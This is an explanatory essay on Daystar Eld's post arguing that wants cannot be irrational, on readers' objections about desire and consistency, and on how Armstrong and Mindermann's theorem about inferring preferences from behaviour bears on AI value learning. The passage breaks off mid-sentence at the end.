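# "You are not too 'irrational' to know your preferences" and whether human values can be learned

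## What the post says and who wrote it

The therapist Daystar Eld posted the essay *You are not too "irrational" to know your preferences* on LessWrong and the EA Forum on 26 November 2024. LessWrong is a forum for people who want to reason better and who often call themselves rationalists. The EA Forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out from evidence how to do the most good. The essay's thesis is that wants are feelings and feelings cannot be irrational, so nobody can be too stupid or too irrational to know what they want.

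The essay is about friends, partners and parents, and AI never comes up in it. But it is relevant to a question in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people actually want. The question is whether people's values are definite enough for a machine to learn, given that people reason badly, contradict themselves and act against their own interests.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who posts on LessWrong, did not write the essay, and he takes a different view in his own posts from that autumn. In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024), he and David Lorell say that people can see their values only through the reward signals their brains receive.

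Daystar Eld is a pen name. In the interview *a therapist for people who think the world might end*, the author gives the name Damon Pourtahmaseb-Sasi, usually shortened to Damon Sasi, and describes dividing work between therapy, fiction and teaching at workshops. The author also worries a good deal about AI, but says in the interview, "I'm not a technical person". The essay relies on clinical experience for its authority. At the top, Daystar Eld lists 13 years as a therapist, including five with clients who included rationalists and effective altruists, and seven years of teaching and directing at more than 20 rationality camps and workshops.

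That experience is the essay's only evidence, as it reports no survey or clinical data. When a reader asked for half a dozen real cases, the author answered that every example came from life or from other people's accounts, and put off adding detail. The essay argues for its claim about what a want is, and readers can check that argument, but its claims about how people come to distrust their wants rest on one practitioner's recollection.

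### The word "rational" as a weapon

Daystar Eld wrote the post against the belief that what feels good or bad to someone depends only on how smart or stupid they are. Anyone who holds this belief can dismiss what another person wants by claiming to be smarter. The author had seen this pattern among students, in families with no intellectual ambitions, and among clients of several nationalities, and had heard of it most often from people describing their parents. Rejected titles for the post included "Two people are enough to form a cult" and "Red flags if dating rationalists".

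Among rationalists, the pattern takes the form of calling a preference irrational. Most people recognise "that's stupid" as an insult, but "that's irrational" can pass for analysis. It also makes the listener doubt themselves, because the community exists to help people be rational. The author wants to stop people from using the word to shame others out of what they want.

To do that, the essay needs a definition. Rationality, for Daystar Eld, means a way of forming beliefs that keeps false ones to a minimum, together with a course of action that fulfils one's goals as far as possible. Beliefs and actions can fail by this standard. Goals cannot, because the standard takes them as given. A test for critics follows. Someone who calls another person's thought or action irrational must first show that they understand that person's goals. They must then show that they have information the person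 lacks, information that bears on whether the action will achieve those goals. A critic who cannot do this is only objecting to the feeling. (The test is a little stricter than the definition requires. A critic with no new information at all might still point out a mistake in someone's reasoning.)

### Ash, Bryce and the ice cream

The main illustration is a conversation between two invented people, Ash and Bryce, on their way home from dinner. Ash sees an ice cream shop and wants to stop because the ice cream will be tasty. Bryce replies that ice cream is a superstimulus, an exaggerated version of something people evolved to enjoy. Bryce adds that it might make Ash gain weight, become less attractive, earn less and die sooner, and that the money would do more good if spent on malaria nets. Ash grants all this but still wants the ice cream, which Bryce calls stupid.

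Bryce's claims about what happens if Ash eats ice cream or spends the money on it may all be true, and each bears on whether Ash should go into the shop. But none is evidence that Ash does not want ice cream, and none shows that wanting it is a mistake. Ash accepts the facts and reports a feeling, and Bryce judges that feeling. The example is ambiguous, though, because "I want to stop in for some ice cream" expresses a plan as well as a want, and several readers objected that Bryce was criticising only the plan.

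Daystar Eld rejects a common defence of Ash, that nobody can be rational all the time and everyone deserves a lapse, because it concedes Bryce's point. Pleasure is among the things Ash cares about, and an action that serves it with acceptable trade-offs is rational by the essay's definition. Daystar Eld writes in a footnote that in many circumstances it is completely rational to buy the ice cream and not donate to malaria nets.

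The dishes example draws the line more sharply, because it moves by steps from a bare want to a claim about the world. Suppose someone wants a partner who helps with housework, although the partner earns five times as much and their time is in that sense worth more. Rationality has nothing to do with it, on Daystar Eld's account. The same goes for wishing that the partner would sometimes wash the dishes as a sign of valuing the other's time. Now suppose the person refuses every other solution and insists that the partner must do the dishes or else does not love them. Here two new things have entered, and reason can examine both:

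- The person now holds a belief, that a partner who leaves the dishes does not love them. Evidence may not support it. Holding beliefs that the evidence does not support is epistemic irrationality.
- The person has also issued an ultimatum, which may wreck a relationship they want to keep. Acting in ways that defeat one's own goals is instrumental irrationality.

The hurt behind the ultimatum can be understandable even though the thought it leads to is false. Daystar Eld adds another case to show that an unusual preference isn't necessarily irrational. Someone might try the alternatives, listen to the arguments and still decide not to live with a person who never does the dishes, however good the relationship is otherwise. Many would find that odd, but to call it irrational they would have to assume that this person shares their values, and Daystar Eld sees no more reason to assume that about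 housework than about ice cream flavours.

Drawing on practice, the author says that so many people believe their own wants are irrational because they assume that if they want something, either all their beliefs about it must be true or they must follow whatever plan comes with the want. Someone who drops both assumptions can admit to wanting something, notice that some of their ideas about it are mistaken, and decide not to pursue it.

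### Conflict, hurt and the demand for reasons

People often want things they can't have together, such as eating ice cream tonight and losing weight. Daystar Eld argues that calling such preferences inconsistent presumes either a single unified self or a mind whose parts must always agree, and that human brains don't work like that. In the author's view, people simply have each want, and inconsistency is a fault only in what they do, when one action undoes another and they end up with neither thing. The essay gives this point a single sentence, which is too little. If both wants are real, someone still has to settle what the person wants on the whole before anyone can act on the person's behalf.

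The post treats hurt feelings the same way it treats wants. In the next scene, Bryce claims only to be honest about Ash's weight and cannot see why Ash would be upset. Daystar Eld describes feelings as lossy heuristics, meaning rough guides that discard much of the information, and as blunt motivations toward things that evolution or conditioning has led people to care about. In the author's view, it makes no sense to tell someone that they should not have a feeling. Feelings can mislead, and people sometimes reason their way out of insecurity or fear, but slowly and, in the author's experience, never under pressure from someone else. Pain also does not show that the critic was right, since a false accusation from a friend hurts too, because it shows how little the friend has understood. The author does not object to painful honesty that the listener has asked for.

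Bryce then asks for a reason. Ash says that the ice cream tastes good and will bring happiness. Bryce does not count these as reasons for ice cream in particular, and suggests finding something equally tasty but healthier. Ash might accept that some other time, but wants ice cream now. Bryce is asking for what rationalists call legibility, which is how far someone can put what they know or feel into a form that others can follow. Most of what people know is hard to make legible, because they lose detail when they put it into words and their listeners miss even more. Daystar Eld concludes that legibility is useful for planning and coordination, and that a want needs no justification to be valid.

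The exemption is limited, because people do owe explanations for their models and predictions, and even more for actions that affect others. Daystar Eld holds that "Because I don't want to" is always a sufficient reason to refuse something. But it does not override what anyone else wants, and other people may respond by trusting the person less or by leaving. The essay's last piece of practical advice concerns communities, where someone may propose that a wise insider settle a disagreement. The author suggests imagining that the insider was asked to rule on whether one is right to prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla. An outsider can have useful views on how to get what one wants. If a preference really is self-destructive, the critic should be able to point to compelling examples in the world.

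### The orthogonality thesis

Daystar Eld closes by placing the argument "in the spirit of the orthogonality thesis", an idea LessWrong's readers know from debates about advanced AI. The thesis is that an agent's intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a very capable system might pursue almost any goal, including a pointless or terrible one. In a reply to a reader, the author said the essay's main point was that the thesis applies to humans too, and that intelligence and values are distinct.

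The orthogonality thesis supports part of the essay's argument. If goals and capability are separate, what people want doesn't show how capable they are, and Daystar Eld compares judging people's intelligence by their preferences to judging their cooking by whether they enjoy a fast food burger. But the thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. The two could still be strongly correlated in actual people, and reasoning could still change what people want. Daystar Eld partly allows for this, and would not be surprised to find some correlation between intelligence and how long a given activity stays enjoyable. The essay's own case for treating wants as beyond rational criticism depends on its earlier claim that wants are experiences, and doesn't need the orthogonality thesis.

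### What there is for a machine to learn

Value learning means having an AI system work out what people value from evidence such as their choices, statements and reactions. If people were so irrational that they wanted nothing in particular behind their bad plans and false beliefs, even a perfect learner would find nothing to learn. If Daystar Eld's argument is right, it removes that worry, at least for wants, because a person can be wrong about nearly everything to do with ice cream and still definitely want some.

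The essay's title can suggest that irrational people have definite wants, that they know what those wants are, and that another person or a machine could discover them. These three claims need separate support, and Daystar Eld argues only for the first two.

The claim that wants exist is the best defended of the three. In a footnote, Daystar Eld concedes that beliefs often influence wants and that those beliefs may be false or badly calibrated, but maintains that the want "just is what it is", like a sensation of hunger or heat. Daystar Eld also concedes that wants change with new or repeated experience, though nobody can change them at will in the moment. Because wants change, there is a limit to what value learning can do. A system's correct record of what someone wanted in March might be out of date by June, and if the want depended on a false belief, the record might be out of date as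 soon as the person learned the truth.

The case for self-knowledge is weaker, and Daystar Eld qualifies it more. Nobody is too stupid to know what they feel, the author writes, but people can be too dissociated, too cut off from their bodies and emotions, and there are "many such cases". Some people have trouble feeling their wants as physical sensations, and some of what people say they want is only what they think they should want. These are exceptions to the title, though a therapist presumably sees them often. The LessWrong post *Preferences are confusing* goes further, claiming that people probably do not know their preferences about most things and cannot reliably discover them by introspection. Its example is whether one's immediate reaction to a mouthful of steamed broccoli is good or bad. The two positions are closer than they look, since Ash can feel a pull toward ice cream tonight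 without knowing how a mouthful of broccoli would feel. *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, a 2024 post by Wentworth and Lorell, is about values, by which they mean whatever a person's beliefs about what they care about refer to. Someone could feel every want clearly and still be mistaken about their values.

The essay gives no argument that an observer could learn what someone wants, and some of it suggests the opposite. If a want can be valid without being legible, the person who has it may be unable to explain it to anyone. Bryce, for example, has a sensible theory of Ash (likes tasty things, cares about health), uses it to come up with a healthier substitute, and gets Ash wrong. Ash can correct Bryce. An observer who saw only the purchase would have a harder time, because it looks the same whether Ash weighed the costs and chose pleasure or meant to walk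 past and gave in. Even an observer who knew that Ash wanted ice cream, a long life and malaria nets for strangers would not know how much of one Ash would give up for another.

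## Whether a want can be irrational

Most readers who disagreed with *You are not too "irrational" to know your preferences* accepted that Ash wants the ice cream and knows it, but disputed whether the want is beyond rational criticism. One objection goes further and denies that human minds divide into beliefs and values at all.

### Acquired tastes

One commenter found the essay useful as advice but doubted it as a description of the mind. The commenter saw no sharp line between wants and beliefs, because experience changes both. Someone might dislike ice cream flavoured with pu-erh tea at first but enjoy it after a few tries. A flavour can also become more attractive because high-status people eat it, or less attractive after food poisoning. People who notice this can set out to change what they want, an ability that the commenter said "breaks orthogonality".

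Daystar Eld agreed that wants develop, but asked how that breaks orthogonality. Another commenter suggested that a clever and conscientious person can work out which preferences would be useful and then cultivate them, so having useful preferences is evidence of both traits. After moving to a new city, this commenter avoids stopping even once at the corner store for ice cream, because one visit could lead to dozens or hundreds more. The commenter sees the choice as between having ice cream many times and not having it at all. Daystar Eld said that this made sense.

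The commenter's point is a fair objection to the essay's claim that preferences are no evidence of intelligence, but it is a weaker reason to call a want irrational. The commenter needs some existing want, such as staying healthy, to decide which tastes to cultivate, and walking past the shop is an action, which people can already criticise under the essay's view. A critic could tell Ash that getting into the habit of stopping there every night was a mistake, but tonight's craving would still not be one.

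Formal work on decisions has begun to cover this kind of self-management. Standard theories let people be uncertain about facts but treat their values as fixed. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, extend one such theory to people who refine their values. They prove a counterpart for value refinement of the theorem that free information is worth having before a decision. They also show that a zero-sum contest between two parties typically becomes one where both can gain when both refine their values. So reasoning can help people decide which values to develop, though that does not make what they feel in the meantime irrational.

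### The Obliqueness Thesis

In a discussion among Daystar Eld's readers, one said that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to humans and cited *The Obliqueness Thesis*, a LessWrong post by the researcher Jessica Taylor. Taylor distinguishes two forms of orthogonality. The weak form holds that arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal. The strong form adds that combining intelligence with a goal is no harder than computing the goal. Taylor rejects both the strong form and the opposite idea that all goals converge as intelligence grows. Taylor thinks greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making every agent's values the same.

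The part that concerns people is an argument from the messiness of brains. To fit the orthogonality thesis, a human brain would need a component that holds values and stays the same while the person learns and reflects. Taylor doubts that there is one, for two reasons:

- Brain regions connect in ways that scientists don't fully understand, and even a part that seems to hold values may work like a learned estimate of how good each action is. Such an estimate mixes built-in values with what experience has taught.
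- People develop the values they act on partly through language, and what they say about their values changes with evidence and reflection. Someone can switch from calling altruism a means to selfish ends to calling it an end in itself, and behave much as before.

An evolved concern with eating enough or being accepted, for example, might survive all this unchanged. But Taylor thinks it would belong to a picture of the world that evolution gave people, and would be unlikely to apply to the world as physics describes it. Taylor concludes that if the orthogonality thesis is true, humans have no identifiable values of the kind it refers to.

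Taylor does not present this argument as a rigorous proof, and it relies partly on how little anyone knows about the brain. Ash's craving can still be definite tonight even if no separate part of Ash's brain stores it. But the argument is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to collect such cravings and find a fixed set of values behind them.

### Consistency

Another commenter argued that desires can be irrational in the same way as beliefs. The essay rejects the idea of inconsistent preferences because a mind has parts that need not agree. The commenter wrote that the same argument, applied to beliefs, would show that beliefs can't be irrational either, which is absurd. The commenter also denied that wants are feelings, because a person can feel happy without being happy about anything, while a desire, like a belief, is always about something. Daystar Eld did not reply to this comment,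 and the essay has no good answer to its first point, because having many parts doesn't make a contradiction rational.

The commenter's simplest example of an irrational set of desires is wanting something to be true while also wanting it to be false. A more exact one comes from the decision theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Let P be how strongly a person believes something, as a probability, and U how strongly they desire it. If A and B cannot both be true, the desire for "A or B" must be an average of the two separate desires, weighted by how likely each is:

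U(A or B) = (U(A) × P(A) + U(B) × P(B)) ÷ P(A or B)

Suppose the ice cream shop has one special flavour each night. Ash thinks there is a 0.2 chance that it is pistachio, which Ash rates at 10, and a 0.3 chance that it is vanilla, which Ash rates at 0. A friend then says that it is one or the other. Ash's rating of this news must be the average of the two ratings weighted by their chances, which is (10 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.3) / 0.5 = 4. If Ash rates the news at 9, the ratings are inconsistent.

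The rule doesn't determine whether pistachio deserves a 10. If Ash swapped the two ratings, the news would be worth 6, and Ash would be just as rational. Other standard conditions work the same way. Transitivity, for example, requires someone who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, to like C at least as much as A. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most decision theorists let people leave some options unranked, provided that they could rank them without breaking these kinds of conditions.

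Desires are also less like beliefs than the commenter suggests. Anyone who believes "A and B" should believe A, but desires don't follow this rule. In *The absence of a logic of desire*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz says he would like to be beaten up and get a billion dollars in compensation, but does not want to be beaten up. Jeffrey's rule allows this because it values being beaten up by averaging over all the ways it could happen, and hardly any come with a billion dollars. Schwarz concludes that rational desire has very few formal constraints.

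Much of this disagreement comes from using one word for two things. Schwarz, in *Blumberg and Hawthorne on weakening desire*, describes an analysis on which a person desires something if, by their own standards, the worlds where it is true are better on average than the worlds where it is false. On that analysis, nobody could desire a thing and its opposite at once, because each would have to be better than the other. Yet Ash can feel both drawn to the shop and reluctant to go in. *Subjective total comparative evaluations* takes economists to mean something else by "preference", which is a person's comparison of the options with everything counted. The consistency rules apply to these total comparisons. They don't apply to Ash's separate pulls, but they would apply to any person or machine that had to combine those pulls into a single ranking and act on it.

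### Ends, means and methamphetamine

Several readers thought that the ice cream story failed to support the essay's claim. One said that Daystar Eld uses "want" both for wanting something for its own sake and for wanting it as a means to something else. This reader thought that nobody can be irrational about the first kind of want, but that a person who wants money because they think it will make them content may be wrong. On this reading, Bryce criticises only Ash's choice of means. Daystar Eld replied that Ash wanted ice cream for its own sake, and that people who value health need not put it first every time. The reader agreed, and decided that the problem was Bryce's presumption and tone.

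A harder version replaces ice cream with methamphetamine and Ash with a drug addict. Bryce now looks like a hero while using much the same words. The commenter who proposed this version also rewrote the scene to support the essay. In the rewrite, Ash mentions a craving but doesn't intend to buy anything, and Bryce says that Ash should want healthy food instead. Bryce would be in the wrong in this scene even if Ash craved methamphetamine.

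Daystar Eld answered that the reasons against methamphetamine are far stronger than those against ice cream, so someone who hears them and takes the drug anyway is much more irrational. On this view, though, choosing to take the drug is still separate from wanting it. The answer is consistent, and it shows that the essay's claim rules out very little. A friend can still argue against the purchase, hide the money and call the plan crazy, as long as they don't call the craving irrational.

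The claim also leaves room for other kinds of criticism. One reader gave the example of a person who wants to inflict suffering and also wants people to enjoy their company. Daystar Eld accepted that the desire to inflict suffering might be inconvenient or dysfunctional, but would not call it wrong to have or express. The two agreed that telling everyone about it would be "ill-advised".

### The smoker

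Weakness of will, or akrasia, is a more direct challenge. The commenter who raised the consistency rule described it as wanting something, such as unhealthy food, while not wanting to want it, and called the unwanted desire instrumentally irrational. On this view, the desire itself is at fault, whether or not the person acts on it.

Another commenter tried to locate the irrationality in the urge itself. A smoker's liking for how smoking feels is not irrational. But the sudden urge for a cigarette also includes a prediction that smoking this one will be a good thing to do, which is false and contradicts everything else the smoker knows.

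A third commenter replied that the prediction behind the urge is often correct in the short term. The smoker expects to feel better after a cigarette and to regret it later, and both happen. Cigarettes can bring a feeling of control, a break from work and some company, and no objective rule determines how much future health these are worth. The long-term wish to quit may also come from fear of looking bad as well as concern for health, and a smoker who keeps smoking while making visible attempts to stop can enjoy the cigarettes and avoid some of the disapproval.

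The commenter who had argued that the urge contains a false prediction replied by defining rationality as acting in line with one's overall values, roughly those a person would arrive at on reflection. The commenter thought smoking was irrational by that standard for the great majority of people, guessing that more than 90 per cent of smokers value their health but weigh it badly. Even if that guess were right, it would mean that most smokers choose badly by their own values, which Daystar Eld could accept without calling the craving irrational.

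Daystar Eld did not join this exchange, but the essay's definition of wants gives the critics some support. It defines them as complex forms of "predicted pain and pleasure", and predictions can be wrong. In reply to another reader, Daystar Eld agreed that correcting a mistaken prediction can change how someone feels. So by the essay's definition, part of a want seems open to correction. But the smoker is an awkward case for the critics too, because this smoker already knows that the cigarette is a bad idea and still wants it. A false prediction therefore can't explain much of the want, unless some part of the mind keeps making that prediction despite this knowledge.

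It is safer to criticize a want by looking at what happens when people keep acting on it. One reader's "Cigarette Principle" is that people who smoke enough cigarettes will die and be unable to smoke any more, so smoking without limit is self-defeating even for someone who cares only about smoking. The reader concluded that people should examine their wants for traps before defending them. That is sensible, but shaming people for their wants can backfire. As the commenter who defended the urge pointed out, a smoker may feel bad, smoke for relief, feel worse for having smoked, and then want the next cigarette even more.

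### Caring less about later

Smoking also raises the question of how much people should care about their own future. Under hyperbolic discounting, the weight a person gives to a future event is roughly inversely proportional to how far away it is. Suppose staying up late to read is worth 6 to someone, and feeling fresh the next day is worth 10. Thirty days before the late night, reading counts for 6/30, or 0.20, and feeling fresh for 10/31, or about 0.32, so the person plans to sleep. One day before, reading counts for 6 and feeling fresh for only 10/2, or 5, so the person plans to read. If each extra day of waiting reduced the weight by the same proportion, the person's preference would never reverse.

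*Akrasia, hyperbolic discounting, and picoeconomics*, an older LessWrong post, calls hyperbolic discounting "inherently irrational" because it makes preferences reverse over time. One of Daystar Eld's readers disagreed, suggesting that the present self may just care much more about itself than about later selves, even those who will exist quite soon. Economists can call that inconsistent over time, the reader wrote, but it is a preference, and preferences are neither rational nor irrational. In *Escaping Paternalism Book Club Rizzo and Whitman Response Part 1*, Rizzo and Whitman similarly say that discounting the welfare of a distant future self is arguably no more irrational than discounting a stranger's, especially if that self will have different values.

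This works as a defence of caring less about the future. It is less convincing as a defence of the reversal, because people can predict that they will change their minds. Someone who pays in the afternoon for an early class and then pays again at midnight to cancel it ends up with less money and no class. Those actions are irrational by the essay's own standard, since one undoes the other. But neither wanting the class in the afternoon nor wanting out of it at midnight has to be a mistake.

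### Preference or mistake

Nobody in the discussion denied that the smoker knows about the craving, but an observer who wants to help still has to work out whether the smoker prefers to smoke or is making a mistake. Suppose two smokers each value their cigarettes at 12. The first thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of serious illness and counts the illness as a loss of 100. The second puts the chance at 20 per cent and counts the illness as a loss of 50. Both expect to lose 10 and gain 12, so both smoke. If the true chance is 20 per cent, the first smoker is making a mistake, because their expected loss is really 20, while the second is getting what they prefer. Taylor makes the general point in *The Obliqueness Thesis* that an agent's choices stay the same if it gives some states of the world a higher probability and places a correspondingly lower value on outcomes there.

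A system that learned values only from purchases could not tell these two apart, yet it should treat them differently, because a warning about the true risk would help only the one who doesn't already know it. The system also could not identify a smoker who gives in against their own judgement and might want help to quit.

Asking people what they want helps, but not always. One commenter recalled refusing to go to school at 15. They told their parents that adult life meant a 40-hour week and even less time for video games, so it was better to have fun now. Their father threatened physical force and visits to psychiatrists. The commenter later explained that the school had moved its start from 8:10 to 7:40, and that when they went to bed earlier they just lay awake. Anyone who had watched this teenager, or listened to their reasons, would probably have recorded a strong preference for video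 games over school, when much of the trouble was lack of sleep.

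## Why behaviour alone does not reveal preferences

Watching Ash for longer would not, by itself, show whether Ash prefers ice cream or is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017, published at NeurIPS in 2018). Even an observer who knew what Ash would do in every possible situation could not work out what Ash wants without a further assumption.

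The paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behaviour. These methods usually assume that people choose the best action available, apart from random mistakes. But people's mistakes follow patterns. In one experiment the paper cites, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. An observer therefore has to infer people's preferences and the patterns in their mistakes at the same time.

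### Policies, rewards and planners

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with three mathematical objects:

- The policy, π, is the full description of what the person does in every situation.
- The reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a score from −1 to 1. The more the person wants it, the higher the score.
- The planner, p, is the rule that turns a reward function into a policy. It contains all the person's good sense, biases and blunders.

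A planner p and a reward function R fit a policy π if p(R) = π. The observer knows only π and has to find p and R, which is like being told the product of two numbers and having to name them. The paper makes this as easy as possible by assuming that the observer knows the whole policy, including what Ash would do if the price doubled or a doctor gave a warning, so further observation could not add anything.

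According to the no-free-lunch theorem, for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is to choose the planner that produces that policy whatever reward function it receives. So even knowing everything a person does would not rule out any reward function.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. For example, doubling every reward is harmless because it leaves the best actions unchanged. Other ambiguities disappear if the observer can watch someone act optimally in enough different environments. The ambiguity between planner and reward remains, because a strange enough planner can fit a person's behaviour in all of them.

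### Four accounts of Ash

Suppose Ash stops at a shop every evening, can buy either ice cream or salad, and always buys ice cream. Suppose too that tonight's choice has no effect on later evenings. At least four accounts fit:

| Account of Ash | Reward for ice cream | Reward for salad | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational ice cream lover | 1 | 0 | Picks the higher reward |
| Self-defeating ice cream hater | −1 | 0 | Picks the lower reward |
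| Indifferent creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Buys ice cream whatever the rewards are |
| Biased salad lover | 0.2 | 0.6 | Adds 0.5 to anything sweet, then picks the higher total |

The salad lover's planner compares 0.7 with 0.6 and picks ice cream, like the other three.

Suppose a helper takes over the shopping. Ash is really the ice cream lover, but the helper settles on the hater's reward function, which is the lover's with the signs reversed, and so buys salad. Ash then gets 0 each evening instead of 1, so the helper's regret, meaning the reward Ash loses, is 1 per evening, or 365 in a year.

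The helper can't avoid the problem by being cautious either. Since rewards run from −1 to 1, Ash can lose at most 2 from one evening's choice, which happens if Ash rates one option at 1 and the other at −1 and gets the wrong one. If the helper tossed a coin, Ash would lose 1 on average in that case. Leaning toward ice cream would reduce the loss if Ash loves it but increase it if Ash hates it. Whatever the helper does, some reward function makes the expected loss at least half the maximum. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general form of this result from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues.

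A comment on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a LessWrong post by Armstrong, gives a more alarming example. An AI system might infer that someone who drinks coffee every morning would rather not drink it but can't wake up without it. By similar reasoning, it might infer that people who have never tried heroin want it and are mistaken to avoid it, since they would be happy on it and would seek more.

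### Simplicity

Most people would dismiss the self-defeating ice cream hater as absurd. When two theories fit the same evidence, scientists often prefer the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. This is usually enough to get around no-free-lunch theorems, but the paper's main result is that it is not enough here. In the NeurIPS reviews (2018) of an earlier draft, one referee found little new in the no-free-lunch theorem and advised Armstrong and Mindermann to emphasise simplicity.

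They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. The argument then has three steps:

1. Anyone who has a planner and reward function that fit can produce the policy by applying one to the other, which takes very little extra code. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy.
2. Anyone who has the policy can build three pairs that fit, again with very little extra code. The indifferent pair joins a planner that always produces the policy to a reward of 0 for everything. The greedy pair joins a planner that picks the highest immediate reward to a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. The anti-greedy pair reverses both halves of the greedy pair.
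3. All three are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits.

In Ash's small world, these three pairs are the creature of habit, the ice cream lover and the ice cream hater. None of them would be useful to a helper if applied to a person's whole life. The greedy pair, for instance, implies that the person wanted every typo they made and every train they missed.

The same trick works on any pair (p, R), including the true one. Let −p be the planner that reverses the reward function it receives and then does what p would do. Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. So even if an observer found the true account of someone, there would be another of about the same length in which that person wants the opposite of everything they actually want, and fails to get it in a way that produces the same behaviour.

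Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any account people would find reasonable is more complex than the three simple pairs. A reasonable account would have to specify how strong each bias is in each situation and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people pay for chocolate more than what they pay for wine. It would also have to settle what counts as a mistake, and people's views on that differ between cultures, between individuals, and even from one occasion to the next. No one has yet found a simple procedure for deriving a reasonable account from behaviour.

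### Normative assumptions

People nevertheless judge what others want all the time, and they often agree. The theorem applies to them too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions, not learned from observation, about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions. One example would be that liking something more never makes a person less likely to choose it, which would rule out the ice cream hater but not the salad lover.

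Economists and machine-learning researchers rely on such assumptions when they infer preferences from choices over time. The methods surveyed in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) assume that people maximise their expected reward, and treat the remaining variation as random shocks. In the largest application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. But the assumption is much less safe for someone trying to give up smoking than for drivers, who mostly do want to reach their destinations.

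Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem assumes that a person has a reward function and concerns only whether someone else could recover it from behaviour. It doesn't show that people lack values or can't know their own. Ash, for example, can know about a craving without having to infer it from receipts.

The theorem doesn't limit prediction either. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model called Chiron, which was trained and tested on data that included 288,307 records of individual people. It predicted individuals' behaviour more accurately than leading general-purpose models, by up to 28.4 per cent in relative terms. But a model that predicted Ash's purchases perfectly would be equally accurate for all four versions of Ash.

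### Asking Ash

If Daystar Eld is right that people can feel what they want, it might seem that the helper only has to ask them. Neither *You are not too "irrational" to know your preferences* nor Armstrong and Mindermann's paper mentions the other, so using either to answer the other requires interpretation.

Saying "I want ice cream" is also behaviour, so it is already part of Ash's policy, and all four accounts can explain it. The ice cream lover says it because it is true. The hater works against their own goals when speaking, as they do when shopping. The creature of habit says it out of habit, and the salad lover says it under the influence of a sweet tooth. When a LessWrong reader suggested that people's statements about their values would rule out the absurd accounts, Armstrong replied similarly that the listener still has to decide whether the speaker is telling the truth.

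Ash's statement breaks the tie only if the helper assumes that sincere reports reflect what people want. Daystar Eld's thesis can serve as that normative assumption. The essay supports it by arguing that noticing a feeling takes no skill in reasoning, but makes an exception for people who are cut off from their feelings. The thesis doesn't refute the theorem, because Armstrong and Mindermann already allow that an observer with the right assumptions could succeed, and nothing in Ash's behaviour shows that this assumption is right.

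A helper who accepts this still can't tell what to buy for Ash. A sincere report rules out the hater and the creature of habit, but not the biased salad lover, who also likes ice cream a little and feels strongly drawn to it every evening. This Ash can truthfully say "I want ice cream" and still be better off by 0.4 with a salad. Daystar Eld is writing about what someone feels at a given moment, whereas a reward function scores the options with everything taken into account. To infer the reward function from the feeling, the helper needs another assumption about when Ash's other wants should override a craving.

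### Could Occam's razor be enough?

A critic on LessWrong argued in 2019 that Armstrong and Mindermann had not shown Occam's razor to be insufficient. The critic accepted that the three pairs are simple, but pointed out that observers have to build them from the policy. If the shortest way to produce a person's policy is to combine their true planner with their true reward function, then each of the three pairs contains the true pair plus a little extra code, so the true pair is the simplest. The true pair might still be enormously complicated, as human behaviour is.

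The critic also objected that the same argument could be made about physics. Physicists explain events by initial conditions and laws. Someone could instead explain the same events by saying that the universe began empty and its only law is a list of everything that happens. The possibility of such a theory doesn't make physicists give up Occam's razor, and the critic saw no reason for psychologists to give it up either.

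Armstrong conceded that the conjecture has much weaker formal support than the rest of the paper, but defended it. He argued that the true pair contains information about how far each of a person's choices falls short of the best one, while in the indifferent and greedy pairs that shortfall is always zero. The true pair must therefore be longer than the other two, unless there is a simple way to calculate people's mistakes from their behaviour. The critic replied that this assumes what it is meant to prove, because the shortest program for the behaviour might already contain the mistakes.

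The critic is right that the conjecture remains open, though the critic also suspects that Occam's razor is insufficient for other reasons. The reversed pair is a bigger obstacle, because it doesn't depend on the conjecture. On a standard way of turning simplicity into probability, each extra bit of code halves a theory's chances, so ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. The reversed pair's extra minus signs don't reliably count against it, though, because which account needs more code depends on the programming language and on how someone writes the program. For example, an instruction to pick the lowest score can be as short as one to pick the highest.

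Theories of preferences also differ from theories of physics when someone acts on them. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagines a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. An engineer could use this theory just as well as Einstein's, because both make the same predictions. But a helper who chose the wrong account of Ash's preferences would buy the wrong food, even if that account predicted Ash's behaviour as well as the right one.

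A commenter in another LessWrong discussion compared normative assumptions to the one behind induction. No one can deduce that the sun will rise tomorrow without assuming, roughly, that the future will resemble the past, yet people would happily build that assumption into an AI system. They might be just as happy with a reasonable assumption about values. This is a good reason not to despair, and Armstrong and Mindermann also hope that a few minimal assumptions and enough data will do. But a mistake about values would be harder to notice. Everyone would know if the sun failed to rise, while a helper who wrongly took Ash for a salad lover could go on predicting Ash's own choices correctly forever.

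### Looking inside

An observer might learn more about someone's preferences by examining how they reach a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. These goals are opposites here, but they lead to the same move. If Alice were a computer program, someone could read the code and see which goal she had, as long as the names in the code meant what they seemed to mean.

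Armstrong returned to that condition in *Learning human preferences* (2020), which distinguishes three kinds of access to an agent:

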